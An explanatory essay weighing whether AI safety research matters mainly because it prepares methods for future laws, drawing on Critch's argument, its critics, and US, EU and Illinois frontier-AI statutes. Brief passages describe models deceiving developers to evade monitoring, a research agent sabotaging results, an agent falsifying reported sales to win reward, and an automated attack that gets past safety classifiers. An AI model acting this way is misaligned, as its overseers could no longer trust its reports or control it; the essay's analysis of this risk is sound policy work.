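# Technical AI safety research as preparation for future regulation

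## The question and the background it needs

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to make AI systems less dangerous or to find out how dangerous they are. Researchers in AI companies, universities and government institutes do this work and publish much of it. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to assess and manage the dangers of those models. The question is whether a safety method published today is valuable mainly because a later law will require developers to use it. The answer matters to anyone choosing which methods to work on, or deciding whether to finish a method that no developer wants this year.

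Some of the research consists of capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a given dangerous thing. To test whether a model can break into computers, for instance, an evaluator builds a small isolated network with a known weakness, hides a file on one of the machines, gives the model a command line and counts how often it retrieves the file. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside one of its Claude models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Alignment training is meant to change how a model tends to behave. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains a second model to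 predict their choices, then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI technology to have or avoid certain large-scale effects, whether or not that pressure has become law. The term comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who argues that safety research can prepare the ground for such demands. Two examples are the wish that no chatbot should help anyone make a nerve agent and the wish that people should always be able to switch a model off.

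### How a demand becomes a duty

Most demands for regulation start out vague. In one exit poll from the American midterm elections of November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Figures like these influence legislators, but they contain no instructions a developer could follow.

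A statute sets out, at least in outline, who must act and which harm they must address. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

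The statute leaves the choice of how to measure any of this to standards and guidance. SB 315 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but does not specify which ones. EU law relies on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. A company that departs from the standard may still comply, but it has to show how.

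California is only now starting to identify its standards. The law described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to convene working groups for this purpose, and to act by 1 January 2028 on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The working groups have few existing standards to adopt. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the 2023 risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the only generally recognised one, but it is voluntary.

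Next, someone has to produce evidence and someone else has to check it. The developer may run a capability evaluation and report the score, or go further and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of British offshore oil installations have had to submit safety cases to a regulator since the 1990s. SB 315 requires a looser document called a "frontier AI framework", which describes how a company approaches catastrophic risk across its models but need not argue that any one of them is safe enough.

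The checking may be done through an independent audit, in which a party that the developer does not control checks the developer's claims or compliance. For independence, SB 315 requires that neither the auditor nor the developer have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

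According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the state's Attorney General can bring an enforcement case in Illinois. The civil penalty can reach $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and $3 million after that.

The steps do not always come in this order. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls and outside audits that is not backed by statute. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that, under the document, governments may later write the same measures into law. Practice can also lead to changes in an existing statute. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend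 updates every year in light of technological developments and international standards, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

### Which steps need a technical method

Public pressure doesn't require technical methods, and statutes often don't either. For example, an official can determine whether SB 315 covers a company from its accounts and computing records. But officials would need capability evaluations to apply the definition of superintelligence in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a federal bill from September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research and the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

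SB 315 imposes quite different kinds of duties. Many of them only require documents that a clerk could check. From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses and main owners. When it releases a model, it must publish the release date, the languages the model supports, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

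Other duties call for an inspection. The framework must cover how the company protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training adjusts) against theft or tampering, and the internal governance that puts the framework into practice. A competent security auditor can examine access controls and interview the people in charge without any new science of AI.

The law's central duties require a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations, and how it judges whether they are adequate. The developer must also address the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A company can write a paragraph on each of these duties without having a method, but it needs valid tests to do what it promises there.

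The incident rules also depend on methods for detecting deception. SB 315 counts it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that this has happened, so the deadline never starts if the developer has no means of noticing the deception.

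Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law's yearly audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor is independent, but the audit is narrower than "verification" may suggest. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, and must assess its internal controls. Read literally, the law would let an auditor confirm that the company ran every test its framework promised without asking whether those tests would have caught the danger. Some auditors may go further, since the law requires them to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

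The same distinction applies to enforcement. A regulator can show from its own records that a company failed to file a report. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of June 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, or its use, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that challenged such an order in court would presumably ask what measurement supported the finding. Whether anyone can yet produce evidence good enough to support one is a separate question.

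### The laws and bills in early December 2026

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is the most explicit about testing. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Until a harmonised standard covers these duties, developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover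 or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems.

The American state laws share a template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois's law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the logic of SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

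Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law was signed on 6 July 2026 and that the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. California has since moved to regulate the auditors. Besides SB 813, it passed a law that sets up a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling the audits the law covers. The digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions no duty on developers to commission an audit.

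The Accord commits its signatories to four layers of control: technical safeguards and monitoring, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Congress has several bills before it but has passed none of them. In late November, Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie counted independent audits, incident reporting, evaluations before release and shutdown mechanisms among the proposals.

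| Instrument | Status and dates | What it requires of frontier developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate models, with adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | Text of the Act |
| California SB 53 | Governor's signature 29 September 2025; in effect since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | California Governor's Office; Tam |
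| California SB 813 | On the statute book since 9 September 2026; agency must act by 1 January 2028 | No direct duty; the state designates verification organisations | CalMatters |
| California AB 1405 | On the statute book since 9 September 2026; register due by 1 January 2029 | No direct duty; auditors must register and stay independent | CalMatters |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended version 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols; meet transparency and reporting duties | Wiley; Skadden |
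| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | File a disclosure statement; publish model reports; report incidents within 72 hours; later, follow a framework and pay for a yearly audit | Illinois General Assembly; Skadden |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026; voluntary | Four layers of control, with an outside auditor or evaluator | Business Standard |
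| Federal bills | Not law in late November 2026 | FRONTIER Act: safety assessments, independent audits, incident reports. AI Kill Switch Act: a technical means of shutdown | Crowell & Moring; Tam |

The federal row is the most likely to change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does most of the work of developing its own successors. Anthropic has also circulated a private draft bill that would have outside evaluators on a federal register regularly review each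 large developer and its models (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

The White House also has a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, separate from the Accord. Officials announced in August that it was complete but would not disclose its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. Varona (2026) describes these recommendations as an attempt to close a gap in federal oversight.

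### Four views of what the research is for

People can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about the value of a safety method published today. On the preparation view, current technical safety research is justified mainly because it prepares methods for future governance demands. On the direct-use view, it is justified mainly because developers apply it to their own systems, with or without a law. On the rules-first view, the law should set the requirement before the methods exist, and developers should have to find the methods or not proceed. On the institutions-first view, political will, legal powers and skilled staff are scarcer than technical methods.

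## The argument that safety research prepares the ground for regulation

The preparation view goes back at least to November 2020, when Critch posted *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers publish and criticise each other's work. Critch scored ten fields by how much they might help with "existential safety", meaning the prevention of AI risks as grave as human extinction. He had formed most of his opinions while working on *ARCHES* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a longer report about steering AI research towards humanity's long-term survival.

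Critch wrote that the main way he could see present technical research helping was by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling governance demands" that would arise over the following 10 to 30 years. He called this the most important kind of work a computer scientist could do for existential safety. His claim is only about existential safety, and a method that does little to prevent extinction could still prevent a lot of ordinary harm.

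### Anticipating, legitimising and fulfilling

Anticipating a demand means working out what people will want from AI technology before the pressure arrives. In 2020 Critch thought that research on fairness and interpretability addressed existing demands. He thought that computational social choice, which studies algorithms for turning many people's preferences into a group decision, addressed a future demand that AI benefit human society and remain under its control. He considered work on this future demand even more important.

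Companies usually fulfil a demand by applying a method that researchers supply. Critch's example of a company responding to demand was Twitter's civic integrity policy, which he attributed to pressure from Twitter's employees and from society.

Critch defines legitimising a demand as making it easier to establish common knowledge that the demand is likely to become a legal or professional standard. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This matters because a company that privately expects a testing requirement may still put off hiring testers if it thinks its rivals will lobby successfully against the requirement. Lobbying looks less promising once all the companies expect the requirement and know that the others do too.

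Critch argues that researchers should demonstrate in advance that a regulation's demands are feasible, and that this is how a technical paper could influence legislators who will never read it.

### How one company weakens the others' excuse

Critch distinguishes consumer demand, such as demand for a faster chatbot, from governance demand. Meeting a consumer demand mostly concerns the customer and the seller, but a company that meets a governance demand also gives everyone else evidence that it can be met. The company may have to contradict competitors that say it can't be met.

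Suppose five developers tell a legislature that nobody can stop a chatbot from helping to make nerve agents without ruining it for legitimate chemists. One developer then releases a filter that prevents this while keeping the chatbot useful to them, and outside testers confirm that it works. The other four can no longer say the task is impossible. They can still say that the filter costs too much or that their own models need a different one. But a legislature can address those objections by extending a deadline or exempting small firms, neither of which would help if the task were impossible.

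There were two partial examples in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators access to verify their safety practices. Anthropic has begun to do this, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). Later that month, six companies accepted outside auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord. These examples are weak evidence for Critch's mechanism, because Anthropic's example was too new to have proved much by then and giving evaluators access doesn't require new science.

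In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in a "Paris call" that commits the companies to some independent testing and to common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta have not signed. The signatories have split from Google and Meta, but so far only by making a promise. If Critch is right, they would put real pressure on the two companies by carrying out the tests and showing that the tests work.

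### Ten years away or one year away

Critch argues that when the techniques needed to meet a demand are ten years of research away, rather than one, large companies can more easily maintain, deliberately or not, that nobody can meet the demand and that it is therefore illegitimate.

Legislative timetables help explain why it matters whether a method is one year or ten years away. Illinois, for example, left about eighteen months between enacting SB 315 and the start of its audit duty. Researchers could finish a one-year project in that time. If the method were ten years away, legislators would have to leave out the duty or impose one that nobody could perform for most of a decade.

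This gives unfinished research additional value. Work that brings a method from ten years away to two makes a future regulatory demand more credible, even if no developer can use the result yet. On the direct-use view, the same work is worth little until someone completes it.

Critch adds the condition that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even if doing so would make a demand look more legitimate. He argues that exaggeration would erode the shared trust that makes legitimacy worth having. For example, if a legislature required developers to detect hidden objectives in their models because researchers had oversold a detector, the first public failure would give companies good reason to doubt later claims that a safety duty was feasible, including true ones.

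Honest researchers must also publish disappointing results, and companies can cite those results to argue against a demand. Research done on Critch's terms will therefore sometimes delay a law.

### The argument as five premises

Critch did not number his premises. Taken apart, the argument needs these five:

1. Legislators avoid demands that look unachievable. Critch says that passing a law or professional standard usually requires its demands to appear technologically achievable. Because he says "usually", one law that ran ahead of the technology would not refute him.
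2. Published methods change what looks achievable. He claims only a modest effect here. If the techniques already exist, companies find it "a bit harder (though still possible)" to deny that a demand is legitimate.
3. Researchers can foresee the demands. Critch tries this himself for computational social choice. He predicts that once companies can build powerful AI that serves its individual users well, economic and political pressure will lead them to sell it widely. Society will then become too complicated and fast-moving for people to monitor, and they will need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. Each step could fail, and he says he may be wrong about the wide distribution.
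4. Meeting the demands lowers the risk. Critch limits this to demands whose fulfilment would help stabilise society, so researchers have to pick those out. Daniel Filan, replying to the post, objected that many real demands will be unjust and do little for existential safety.
5. The methods would not appear in time otherwise. This depends on the field. Critch expects companies to pay for robustness, which keeps a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions, because they can't sell products without it. They have much less reason to pay for methods that let outsiders hold them to account.

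If all five hold, preparation is valuable. But they don't show that preparation is the main value of safety research, because the same research might do more good when developers apply it to their own systems. Critch therefore also has to argue that direct use does little for existential safety, which he does when he explains his scores.

### Why he rated accountability high and alignment low

Critch gave accountability research and interpretability research 8 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety. He gave preference learning 1 out of 10.

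Critch's case for accountability starts from a comparison with drug companies. A company that wants to develop synthetic viruses generally has to be certified, follow standard safety protocols and submit to outside audits. In 2020 a technology company could build almost any algorithm in private, however dangerous, and make up its own rules for handling it. Critch hoped researchers who worked on making AI products accountable would come to see that the companies were not accountable enough either. He also thought a society could regulate private computing more easily if researchers had already worked out what accountability is and how to achieve it. He admitted that the technical work in the field was highly undeveloped.

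Critch expected interpretability to help in three ways. Developers would misjudge their own systems less often. Outsiders could hold a system's designers accountable for the principles built into it, perhaps before those principles had done large-scale harm. Competing institutions and countries might also find it easier to cooperate and agree on treaties, because each could partly see what the other's AI was doing. He thought this last use might be the most important.

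Preference learning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, teaches a machine what people want in a form that can guide its actions. Critch thought companies would mostly use preference learning to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and show them advertisements. The advertising industry had always needed such models, so he did not expect the field to become neglected.

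Critch extended this low opinion to alignment research in general, writing that progress in alignment speeds up the release of powerful systems and so shortens the time society has to establish international treaties. In the comments on the post, he explained his reasoning using robustness as an example. He assumed, roughly, that companies release a technology once it reaches a certain level of reliability. Suppose a company will release an autonomous agent once it makes fewer than one serious error in a thousand tasks. If a new training method gets the agent there in 2028 instead of 2030, the error rate on release day is the same, but governments have two fewer years to negotiate. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that developers weigh reliability against other qualities, so better methods would make the released systems more reliable.

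Critch also doubted that a world full of well-aligned assistants would be safe. Giving everyone an AI that faithfully serves its user increases everyone's power to act, and he argued that this could hasten a destructive outcome as easily as prevent one. He thought an existential catastrophe would most likely come from problems other than a system failing to do what its users or creators want.

Critch's argument about release dates is a problem for interpretability, the field he favours. He expected interpretability to become a crucial bottleneck in product development for many companies. If so, progress in interpretability should bring releases forward too. He partly conceded this, saying he might become less excited about the field if all the work turned towards commercial or military goals. His high score for interpretability therefore depends on outsiders, such as auditors and foreign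 governments, also using the methods.

### Policies that need methods nobody has

Other researchers have since approached the problem from the policy side, in a field called technical AI governance. In *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024), Anka Reuel, Lisa Soder and colleagues surveyed policy documents from public institutions in the EU, the United States and China. They compared what the proposed measures would require with what existing techniques could do, and found significant gaps.

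Reuel and colleagues' finding complicates Critch's first premise. If legislators avoided everything that looked infeasible, few such gaps would exist. However, policy documents commit a government to less than a statute does, and officials may not have known that the techniques were missing. Reuel and colleagues want more technical research and more technical experts inside government, so they treat the lack of methods as one of two shortages, while Critch treats it as the main one.

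*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by a larger group that included Reuel, turned the gaps into a research agenda. It defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. It sorts the open problems partly by what an overseer must be able to do, such as assess a system, get access to it or verify a claim about it. One problem is how to verify which data a developer used to train a model. Preparing for governance is by definition the purpose of this field, but the paper does not claim that it is the main purpose of safety research as a whole.

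### Working backwards from a safety case

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, have used safety cases to identify missing research. Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so the researchers write sketches. They start with the conclusion that a regulator or developer would want to reach, break it down into the claims it depends on, and identify which ones nobody can yet support.

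*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company would train the agent through debate, in which another capable AI system points out flaws in its answers. The conclusion that the agent is safe enough rests on four claims:

- The agent has become good at the debate game.
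- Being good at the game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest while the company is using it.
- The company can tolerate some errors in the work it gives the agent.

Each claim leads to research questions. To support the claim about honesty, for instance, researchers have to find out whether a dishonest debater can beat an honest one. Buhl and colleagues list open problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument became compelling.

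This approach only requires researchers to assume that someone will eventually ask why a system is safe enough, so they don't have to guess the wording of a future statute. That person could just as well be the company's own chief executive as a regulator, which gives a supporter of the direct-use view equal reason to work on the sketches.

### Checking whether another country keeps its word

Under a treaty on AI, each government would want to verify that the others were complying. If two countries agreed to limit the size of training runs, for example, inspectors could visit data centres, provided they knew where all of them were. Developers might also use cryptography to prove something about a computation without revealing the model, or the hardware might record how operators used it.

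In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They describe the paper as preparation for more capable systems that may need more ambitious measures, and acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

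There is no agreement yet for these methods to verify. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. The incident channel was not operational by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

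Critch's word "mainly" fits this research better than most safety work. A company has little commercial reason to prove to a foreign government what it did not train, so the methods will probably get little use unless governments ask for them. Shih and colleagues do not say what other safety research is for.

### Asking for the tools first

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,386 signatories by mid-September, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may need "the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across all the leading developers. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, though there is no agreement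 yet to use them.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in one country, or in many, build AIs that exceed a set level of capability.

Governments can already hold back individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials judged it similarly capable. Slowing every leading developer in several countries at once is harder, because each would need to know that the others had slowed too.

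Many of the signatories' reasons resemble Critch's. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, wants the tools built "before we need them". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, collects other comments. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether or when anyone should slow AI development, but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing so. A Google DeepMind employee who goes by Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will keep behaving well when it matters, and that the option to slow down is necessary until they can.

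Critch wants methods to exist so that governments can make demands, which is the usual order in the preparation view. Xerxes reverses this order and wants governments to be able to slow development because the methods do not exist yet.

Someone could sign the statement without accepting Critch's "mainly". The signatories ask for both governance and technical tools, and only for pacing. Many of them also do safety research that their employers apply directly, and nothing in the text suggests they consider this work less important.

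Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, thought the statement was too soft. He objected in particular to the phrase "develop security measures" because it suggests that ordinary techniques could solve the problem. He thinks human security measures would be futile against AI that rapidly improves itself. His complaint is close to Critch's warning about exaggeration, since in both cases people may come to believe that a demand can be met when nobody has shown that it can.

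## The argument that safety research pays off when developers use it

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano gave what he called a standard argument for working on alignment. AI systems may try to do things that nobody wants, not even the companies that built them. This could be very bad if the systems are much more competent than people. If developers get better at controlling what their systems try to do, fewer systems will behave this way.

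Suppose a company trains an agent to run an online shop and rewards it based on the sales figures it reports. The agent may learn to falsify the figures. If a researcher finds a training method that prevents this, the method reduces the risk as soon as the company uses it, even if no legislature knows about the problem.

Critch named two main ways alignment research could help prevent an existential catastrophe. It could serve as a metaphor for keeping the global effects of AI compatible with human existence, or people could use it to control powerful AI built specifically to make the world safer. He thought the second use came close to taking over the world in the name of safety. Christiano answered that his own argument was not metaphorical, and that aligned AI could also do modest things like helping people negotiate and draft agreements.

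Daniel Filan thought Critch had missed a third and more viable way, in which alignment methods let people build powerful systems that behave as planned without endangering humanity. He presumed that people should build such systems, either because they are useful or because they can help regulate other AI. He cited arguments associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that powerful systems are hard to align. Developers may fail to specify the right objective, or training may produce a system that pursues a different one. If such failures can be catastrophic, alignment is necessary for humanity's survival, though it may not be sufficient.

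### Which risks companies will handle anyway

Christiano asked which step of his argument Critch rejected. He suggested that Critch might think developers will learn to control their systems in any case, that they won't release a system until they can control it, or that other risks matter more. Critch replied that he expected companies to wait until a system was reliable before releasing it, and that he worried more about a society full of systems that each serve their own user well.

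Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised Critch's post for a newsletter, concluded that he and Critch disagreed mainly about the relative importance of risks. Critch thought companies already had strong enough incentives to make their systems reliable and responsive to what people want, and that governance would be much harder.

Shah also thought the incentives were strong, and this was the main reason he put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at only 10% if nobody made a special effort to protect the long-term future. He suggested that he and Critch might agree about incentives and differ mostly about whether society's default ways of governing AI would be good enough, with Shah much more optimistic that they would. But even if companies do most of the work unprompted, direct-use research could still do a lot to reduce a 10% chance of catastrophe.

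A commenter, Nisan, doubted that companies would set their standards high enough. A product can pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits but still have a dangerous flaw. Nisan would accept Critch's low opinion of alignment research only if products that passed those checks were aligned well enough not to end the world.

### A fixed bar or a trade-off

Critch thinks reliability matters so much in decisions to release a technology that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. He therefore expects better methods to change the release date and little else, though he thinks researchers could still learn a lot from studying robustness.

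In Christiano's alternative, a company might release a system once the sum of its reliability and its speed reaches some threshold. If a method improved reliability, the system would then be more reliable and somewhat slower when released.

As an illustration, suppose a product's reliability after *t* months of development is 60 + 2*t* and its speed is 50 + 3*t*. Suppose also that a new safety method adds 10 points to reliability and doesn't affect speed.

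Suppose the company launches when reliability reaches 80, as in Critch's model. Without the method, reliability in month *t* is 60 + 2*t*, so the company launches in month 10. With the method, reliability is 70 + 2*t*, so the company launches in month 5 and users get the same reliability five months earlier.

In Christiano's model, the company launches when reliability and speed add up to 160. Without the method, 110 + 5*t* = 160, so the company again launches in month 10, with both at 80. With the method, 120 + 5*t* = 160, so it launches in month 8, with reliability at 86 and speed at 74. The company uses 4 points of the method's 10-point improvement to launch earlier, and users get the other 6 as higher reliability.

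How many points of reliability reach users depends on how much the company cares about speed. If a point of speed counts *w* times as much as a point of reliability, the method raises reliability at launch by 10 × 3*w* / (2 + 3*w*). This gives Christiano's 6 points when *w* is 1 and zero when *w* is 0, which is Critch's case. If *w* is 0.1, users get only about 1.3 points and the launch comes more than four months earlier. So Critch's conclusion roughly holds even if companies care a little about qualities other than reliability. Neither Critch nor Christiano offered data on how much companies care about those qualities.

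Christiano's model also leaves part of Critch's worry about time unanswered, because the launch still comes two months earlier. Someone who thinks governments badly need those months might not accept 6 points of reliability in exchange.

### Adding a law to the example

Now suppose a law forbids anyone to launch the product until its reliability reaches 90. The company can then launch in month 10 if it uses the method, but has to wait until month 15 if it doesn't.

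| Rule for launching | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits for reliability of 80 | Month 10, reliability 80 | Month 5, reliability 80 |
| Company waits for reliability plus speed of 160 | Month 10, reliability 80 | Month 8, reliability 86 |
| Law requires reliability of 90 | Month 15, reliability 90 | Month 10, reliability 90 |

If the law is certain to pass, the method only brings the launch forward, as Critch complained. The method improves safety when it affects whether the law passes. Suppose the legislature won't accept any rule that delays the product beyond month 10. The method lets the legislature require reliability of 90, rather than leave reliability at 80, and the product still launches in month 10. On Critch's model, a safety method can therefore improve safety through law even when voluntary use of it achieves nothing.

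The law also makes the dispute about companies less important. A company that follows Christiano's rule would like to launch in month 10 without the method or month 8 with it, but the law makes it wait until month 15 without the method or month 10 with it. A company that follows Critch's rule would launch on the same dates.

### Safeguards that no law required

Companies have adopted some safety methods that the law did not require. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that the company first published in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic promised to introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

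Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment rules are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet these rules, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are models that check users' inputs and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, before the EU's duties for the most capable models began that August.

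Anthropic credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards, and considers the cost to the company reasonable. Some other companies have introduced classifiers against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in publishing one.

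The classifiers' effect is harder to judge. Anthropic's account gives no figure for the share of attacks they stop. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier defeat the vast majority of human attackers, but that the UK AI Security Institute has introduced an automated attack that gets past them. The result against human attackers is encouraging for a safeguard aimed at people with modest resources, unless those people also get automated attacks. It also measures only how often people get past a filter, not how many attempts to make weapons the filter has prevented.

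This example also does not show whether Critch or Christiano is right about release dates. Anthropic's policy at the time was much like Critch's fixed bar, since it made release conditional on the safeguards. The classifiers let Anthropic release its models sooner if it would otherwise have held them back, or made the released models safer if it would have released them anyway.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

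Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't provide those safeguards. The new version drops that commitment.

According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version of the old promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

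Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to keeping its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic's main reason is competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

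Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

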